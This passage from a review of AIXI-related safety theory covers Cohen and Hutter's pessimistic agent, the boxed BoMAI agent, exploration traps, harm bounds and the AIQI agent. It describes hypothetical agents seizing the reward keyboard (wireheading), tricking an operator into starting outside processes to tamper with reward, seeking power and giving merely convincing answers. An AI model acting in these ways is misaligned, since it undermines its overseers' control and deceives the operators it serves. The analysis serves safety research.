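Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to 0. They assume that the agent's classes of models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number. The results are possible because every world-model either comes to agree with what the agent experiences or loses its weight, so the worst of the selected models is eventually not much worse than reality.

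The agent does more than imitate the mentor. If the mentor always chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5, the mentor averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time for every value of β, so an observer could eventually tell the two apart.

### Respecting precedent

According to the main safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event E that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first.

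To prove this, Cohen and Hutter consider a world-model that is identical to the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. This is the same kind of threat as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it keeps the agent away from possible disasters rather than from better options.

As long as this model is among those the agent selects, any plan that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else, or it defers to the mentor if every plan is worth 0. Until E happens, the threatening model keeps a constant fraction c of the true environment's weight. It can drop out of the selection only if the true environment itself loses too much weight, which is unlikely. The probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k. If w is that initial weight, then

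P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

This bound requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.99 gives a bound of −999, which is no guarantee. A 95% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the agent for a while before it starts to act, which would give the true environment a much larger weight. If that weight rose to 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough.

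The designers don't have to describe E, but the theorem requires that some program with limited time and memory could recognize it from the agent's history and next action. The number c also depends on E, so designers who have not thought of a particular disaster cannot calculate c for it and cannot check whether their β is high enough. They can know only that a given β covers every event whose c is above a certain level.

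A related result is that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism might also discourage wireheading. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard on which people enter its reward, to test whether reward is the number typed or the operators' satisfaction. A pessimistic agent that selects both explanations would expect little reward from this plan, because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operators. They describe this argument as a plausible motivation, not a settled conclusion.

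### Objections to the pessimistic agent

The theorem about precedent covers good events as well as bad ones. If nobody in the agent's experience has cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cure it. Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with a β of 0.99 to outperform human mentors, because people often overlook patterns that their observations make 99% certain. However, the safety guarantee may need a β much closer to 1, as in the examples above. Cohen and Hutter do not show that a single value would make the agent both safe and much better than its mentor.

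The mentor also has to be trustworthy, since the theorem makes an exception for anything the mentor does. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out dangerous plans, not recognize them, and a person may be very unlikely to stumble on a complicated plan whose danger they would not notice. But a high β makes the agent's worst-case values low, so it may need the mentor constantly at first. The theorem guarantees that this will end, but not when. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy had proved a bound on the losses of a similar agent, but for a finite set of models and an environment with fully observable states.

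It is easiest to assume that the agent's class of models contains the truth if the class is very large. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class so large that the assumption becomes "innocuous". But the grain-of-truth problem returns if the world contains the computer that runs the agent, or another agent of the same kind.

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm plans to within any chosen margin ε of the best worst-case value by considering every possible future up to a certain length. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step can turn out in eight ways. If the discount is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the algorithm has to look 44 steps ahead and consider 8⁴⁴ futures, or about 5 × 10³⁹, before each action.

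### Intractable or uncomputable?

Cohen and Hutter call their agent intractable, whereas the earlier tests require an uncomputable one. Whether their agent qualifies depends on its class of models. If every model in the class runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps), a program can list the models and calculate their predictions. The algorithm then works in principle, and the approximate agent is computable.

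If the class contains every computable world-model, no program can calculate the agent's beliefs. If one could, another program could use those beliefs to generate an environment that the agent would never learn to predict. The safety theorem applies to both versions of the agent.

The paper is a counterexample to the literal claim that only tractable safety theory was accepted, because Cohen and Hutter explicitly say that they gave up tractability to get their guarantee. It meets the stricter requirement only in its most general case, which they do not emphasize. In other respects, it is stronger evidence than the UAI paper. Its title, abstract and main theorems all concern cautious behavior by advanced agents, and it offers no practical algorithm that could explain its acceptance.

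### An unambitious agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to remove an agent's incentive to seek power. They describe an agent called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). The paper appeared in 2020 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to the references in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

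BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. It maximizes only the rewards in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. If the operator leaves early, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. All the rewards it maximizes are therefore fixed before its text can affect the outside world, so power outside the room can't increase them.

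BoMAI could still be dangerous if its model of this arrangement were wrong. For example, the model might equate reward with the number stored in a memory cell, and predict that BoMAI could change that number by tricking the operator into starting an outside process. This model would fit all of BoMAI's experience if nobody had ever tampered with the cell.

Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such beliefs by penalizing models that use a lot of memory during an episode. If the penalty factor is 0.1, each extra memory cell divides a model's prior weight by ten. An accurate model can leave out the outside world until the episode ends, but a model in which BoMAI's actions affect its reward through the outside world has to include it during the episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that this always takes more memory, and prove that, if so, a severe enough penalty makes the probability that BoMAI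 eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a public leaderboard for learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. They treat this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. The theorem does not cover early episodes, before BoMAI has learned enough. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

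BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable". It also appears to be uncomputable, because the programs it considers include some that eventually stop responding. It treats these as giving a reward of 0 from then on, but no program can always identify them. The abstract describes unaligned general intelligence as an existential threat, so for anyone who counts AAAI as a respected venue, the paper is at least as clear a counterexample as the two at UAI and COLT.

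### Why these agents need a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why it is dangerous for an agent to learn by exploring on its own, as Thompson sampling does. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2016 that asymptotically optimal agents have to explore traps. The 2020 paper generalizes this warning by proving that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, then with probability 1 every possible event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

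One such event is the agent's own destruction. If it never happens, the agent must have lost the ability to cause it, and such an agent could do very little in the real world. Cohen and colleagues call this agent incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are asymptotically optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or is no longer regularly available.

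The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence of actions after 50 attempts. Another computable environment is identical to the true one except that the 51st attempt leads to perfect rewards forever. The agent cannot distinguish the two without another attempt, and its guarantee covers both, so it has to try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

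The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. This assumption is mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore this much even without it.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. In one example with a discount of 0.9, a safe action always earns 0.5. Another action earns 0 but might start to earn 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 that it never will. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never earn 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues consider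 this reasonable behavior in a dangerous world, although theorists had treated it as a defect of AIXI.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, an approximation of Mentee did better than the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

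### Later work on harm bounds and universal agents

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar argument to limit the risk of a single action. A Bayesian system considers many theories of the world, each of which predicts how likely the action is to cause harm. For any small δ, the following bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value of (theory's current weight × the harm it predicts) / (δ × the true theory's prior weight).

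As with the pessimistic agent, the bound works because the true theory is unlikely to lose much of its initial weight. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the true theory started with a weight of 0.1. If the most alarming theory now has a weight of 0.001 and predicts a 50% chance of harm, the true probability of harm is at most (0.001 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5%. If that theory had a weight of 0.02 instead, the bound would be 100%, which is uninformative.

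Unlike a complete plan for an ideal agent, the bound can be used to decide whether to block an existing system's action. But it requires the true theory to be among those considered, and nobody knows that theory's prior weight. The inequality holds whether or not the theories are computable, so the paper is not a clear example of safety theory about an uncomputable agent.

Theorists have also continued to study universal agents without a safety aim. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) say they aim to widen the range of known universal agents. They introduce an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of its environment, and prove that it comes within any chosen margin of optimal behavior if its class of predictors contains a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. The agent takes random actions at a constant rate, so it will eventually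 try any short sequence of actions that remains available. If one of these could destroy it, the argument about curiosity applies to this agent too.

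## Prizes, citations and later use of these papers

Some of the papers on AIXI and related agents won prizes, and some became the basis of later research. A prize shows that a conference's organizers valued a paper, but not necessarily for its relevance to safety. Later use can be weaker evidence of a paper's influence when researchers are building on their own results.

### Prizes at AGI and UAI

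At the 2011 AGI conference, Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for two papers, one on the delusion box and one on self-modification. The $1,000 prize was for the strongest contribution to AGI theory. On the AGI Conference's web page *Prizes* (2009, updated September 2011), the organizers called the papers "important steps in bridging the gap" between the mathematical theory of AGI and the work of building such systems and embedding them in the world. They did not mention safety. They described the delusion-box paper only as an analysis of what happens when a theoretical agent meets the real world, without adding that the agent might deceive itself.

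That year's best paper prize went to a team that used recurrent neural networks to learn in environments an agent can only partly observe. The organizers praised this work too for bringing standard methods closer to real-world problems. They valued theory about uncomputable agents partly as a step toward practical systems, even though AIXI was a standard model at the conference.

The conference covered travel and registration costs for twelve students, including Tom Everitt, then at Stockholm University. Five years later, he was the first author of the AGI papers on self-modification and on value reinforcement learning.

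Orseau and Ring won again in 2012, receiving the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea, according to MIRI's introduction to its 2013 interview with Orseau. They apparently shared it, because IIIM, a research institute in Iceland, reported that the award went to its director, Kristinn Thórisson, and two collaborators for a design for attention mechanisms, "and to one other paper". Orseau and Ring had two papers at the 2012 conference, one on space-time embedding and one on agents whose memory can be altered. MIRI did not specify which won, but the space-time embedding paper seems likelier because the prize rewards ideas.

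Hutter, who invented AIXI, had close ties to the AGI conference. According to the AGI Conference's *Kurzweil Prizes*, the program committee chairs selected the 2010 winners with advice from reviewers, and Ben Goertzel (steering committee chair), Ray Kurzweil (sponsor) and Hutter (that year's conference chair) ratified the choice. An announcement by the AGI Conference (2016) lists Hutter and Goertzel as chairs of the whole conference series. Hutter also co-authored both papers that Everitt presented that year. None of this shows that he influenced decisions about his own papers, but it makes a prize or an acceptance at AGI weaker evidence of interest in the wider field than the same recognition at UAI.

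UAI gave its 2016 Best Student Paper award to the paper on Thompson sampling by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter. The Future of Humanity Institute, which announced the award, noted that Leike had done the research before joining the institute. In 2017, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which covers the whole field, included a five-page account of the work, *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017), in its track for the best papers from sister conferences. This version again presented a result about learning in very general environments. Neither conference depends on AIXI researchers, and both recognized the work as learning theory rather than safety research.

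The grain-of-truth paper appeared at the same UAI meeting but did not receive this award. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its *FHI Annual Review 2016*, credited the paper with resolving "a longstanding open problem in game theory", and MIRI used almost the same words. Researchers from both organizations co-wrote the paper, so this praise is weak evidence of what game theorists thought.

### The first users were often the authors

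Leike and Hutter's 2015 COLT result on bad priors soon led to the Thompson sampling paper that won the award at UAI, which they co-wrote partly in reply to their own theorem. Leike and colleagues began the paper by explaining that such negative results put the Bayesian approach to general reinforcement learning "into question". They then set out to "remedy the situation" by proving that Thompson sampling, a much older Bayesian method, is asymptotically optimal even in very general environments.

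Orseau likewise found a fault in the knowledge-seeking agent that he and Ring had recommended in 2011. The agent does not consistently use a delusion box, because it learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself. But Orseau told MIRI in 2013 that it works only in environments without randomness. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He acknowledged that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

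The agent has this fault because it prefers improbable histories, and noise easily produces them. Suppose each flicker on the screen is like the flip of a fair coin. If the agent considers only environments without randomness, each flip rules out about half of the remaining weight. After 20 flips, only about a millionth of the original weight is left, so the agent seems to have learned a great deal. An agent that also considered a random coin would soon become confident in that explanation and learn almost nothing from further flips.

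Orseau was then finishing a paper with Lattimore and Hutter for the 2013 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory. It was about a knowledge-seeking agent for all stochastic computable environments. He still thought knowledge-seeking might be the only nontrivial goal that an agent cannot fake by manipulating its environment, though he said he was not completely sure.

Ring moved on to other research, and by May 2016 he was running Cogitai, a startup he had co-founded to work on systems that learn continually. His publication list (Ring, 2016) contains no joint papers with Orseau after 2012. On the same university page, he describes their work as being about "the safety of infinitely powerful AI (and not-quite-so-powerful AI)". The delusion-box paper had not named safety as its aim, so either he had always thought of the work that way or the label became more natural as the field of AI safety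 grew.

Safety researchers noticed the 2016 AGI papers immediately. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed three papers by Hutter's group under AI alignment, covering self-modification, wireheading, and death and suicide in universal AI. MIRI already had a connection to this work, since it had supported the workshop that led to the self-modification paper. In that paper, Everitt and colleagues thank Leike and Orseau, who had both published earlier results on AIXI, for reading drafts.

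The table lists six later works, chosen because they extend or apply one of the earlier results rather than just mention it. They show what kinds of people have built on the theory but, because they are not a random sample, not how often each kind has done so.

| Earlier result | Later work | What it does with the result | Connection to the original authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeking agent, 2011 | Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's 2013 agent | Removes the attraction to noise | Orseau worked on both |
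| Bad priors, 2015 | Leike and colleagues on Thompson sampling | Offers a remedy | Leike and Hutter worked on both |
| Bad priors, 2015 | Meulemans and colleagues on multi-agent learning | Cites the dogmatic prior as a limit on AIXI | Most of the authors work at Google, where Hutter also works |
| Self-modification, 2016 | Tětek and colleagues | Tests the theorem on imperfect agents | No authors in common |
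| Grain of truth, 2016 | Wyeth and colleagues | Solves the original problem for known games | Leike and Taylor worked on both |
| Grain of truth, 2016 | Kim and Lee | Uses reflective oracles for a new agent | No authors in common |

Tětek and colleagues tested the 2016 theorem, which is better evidence of its use than a citation in a list of related work.

### A universal agent from KAIST

Kim and Lee, of the South Korean university KAIST, cite Orseau and Ring's 2012 research and the 2016 paper on self-modification in their 2026 paper, but only to support one sentence, which says that AIXI is a useful model of "powerful goal-driven AIs". Their proofs don't depend on either. The research on the grain of truth is more important to their paper because it supplies a class of hypotheses in which their agent's guarantees can hold. A citation index would count all these citations equally.

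They found their problem in the AIXI literature as well. AIXI is model-based, meaning it predicts how its environment will behave and then plans. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning a program learns directly which actions lead to high rewards. Several earlier publications, including surveys and the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, had described the search for a model-free universal agent as an open problem, which gave researchers elsewhere something specific to solve.

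Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), predicts the return from each possible action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It has to learn from past returns, but a return takes time to observe. With a discount of 0.9, the first 44 rewards carry 99% of the weight, so at step 1,000 the agent does not yet have all 44 rewards for any of the previous 43 steps.

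AIQI avoids this difficulty by using past returns only at regular intervals long enough for each return to be complete. If the interval is 50, it predicts the return at step 1,000 from its history and from the returns at steps 950, 900, 850 and so on. At step 1,001 it uses those at steps 951, 901 and 851. It therefore needs 50 predictors, used in turn.

Each predictor is a weighted average of many hypotheses, like AIXI's universal mixture, except that the hypotheses are about returns instead of environments. The proof requires one of these hypotheses to be true. But the return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which depends on its predictions. The true hypothesis must therefore describe the effects of the predictors that contain it.

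This is a grain-of-truth problem even when no other agent is present. Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle, as the 2016 paper did. Their hypothesis class includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program with the oracle can estimate, and they assume that the environment is of this kind too. AIQI's own behavior then falls within the class if the agent may break ties at random, as the oracle does.

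AIXI lacks the resulting guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that for every deterministic agent, including AIXI, some environment exists where its shortfall from the best achievable value keeps returning to about 1/4. AIQI occasionally acts at random, and with suitable settings its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen margin. Kim and Lee applied their method to Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions, and proved it near-optimal without some of the strong assumptions that Catt, Hutter and others made in 2023. They also tested a computable approximation of AIQI.

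### From a path to AGI to a theoretical limit

In a 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau called AIXI a "tour de force" that unites learning, planning, exploration and other features of intelligence in one simple definition. He thought nobody could seriously tackle AGI without understanding it. He considered approximating AIXI a very plausible way to build AGI, although making the computation feasible would probably require several new ideas. However, he preferred an agent that learns how to model its environment.

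He also argued for theory over more practical designs, saying he could not see how anyone would gain confidence that a complicated cognitive architecture would work on its own for decades. He thought a simple design with a proof of convergence could offer confidence for "more than a few days ahead". This is a reasonable argument for proofs, but a proof about an uncomputable agent justifies that confidence in a real machine only if someone also proves that the machine behaves like that agent.

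Orseau expected his research with Ring on space-time embedding to be "probably not very relevant" to applied machine learning, though very important for AGI. By 2016, Leike was less enthusiastic about AIXI itself. He concluded in his thesis that, because of the results on bad priors, AIXI could no longer be considered a gold standard. He knew the theory well, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the disagreement.

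By 2026, Orseau was at Google DeepMind and had co-written *From AGI to ASI*, a long study of how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Its fourteen authors all list DeepMind as an affiliation. They include Hutter, Shane Legg, who proposed the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence with him, and Cole Wyeth, who led the 2025 extension of the grain-of-truth result. The study is evidence that a major industrial laboratory publishes work based on AIXI, but the theory came to the laboratory with several of the people who had developed it. The other ten authors also put their names to the study, though people who co-write a long report do not necessarily have a considered opinion of every section.

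The study describes universal AI as "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit". It uses the Legg-Hutter score as a scale, with human-level AGI near the beginning, artificial superintelligence (ASI) later, and AIXI at the far end. ASI would outperform large groups of human experts at almost everything. Nobody can calculate the score, and the study does not try to, but it helps explain what "more intelligent" could mean for systems with very different abilities.

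*From AGI to ASI* also uses the theory to argue that present methods might go further than their critics expect. Training a large model to predict varied data can be seen as an approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI needs planning to do. If both points are right, a very large predictive model with some added planning could become a highly general agent. The study calls its arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and notes that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. An industrial laboratory's forecast thus used AIQI in the same year that the university paper on it appeared.

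The study acknowledges that AIXI is uncomputable, that practical algorithms based on it do not scale, and that modern AI is "arguably" not driven mainly by this research. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of an engine without providing a plan for one. The study is much less optimistic than Orseau, one of its co-authors, was in 2013, when he hoped that approximating AIXI might lead to AGI.

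Its other criticisms match problems that theorists had studied since 2011. It points out that AIXI cannot represent itself or other AIXIs as parts of the world, and credits the 2025 framework by Meulemans and colleagues with addressing this. It lists MIRI's reflective oracles and theory of logical induction among the alternatives that AIXI's limitations have inspired. It also questions whether average performance across all computable worlds is the right measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. Its list of shortcomings does not include wireheading or self-modification. The list concerns how well AIXI describes intelligence, so the dangers of an ideal agent are largely a separate subject.

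The study treats the choice of universal Turing machine surprisingly lightly. It says the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit, because any such machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, but may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. Leike and Hutter's result on bad priors shows that this argument holds only for predictors, not for agents like AIXI.

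*From AGI to ASI* proposes, as a possible remedy, collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training on it. Whether this would correct a dogmatic prior depends on the data. One record in the agent's own history of a departure from its dogma followed by a reward would refute the threat of zero reward, but books about other people who took risks and prospered would not, because the threatening hypothesis predicts the same books for as long as the agent obeys.
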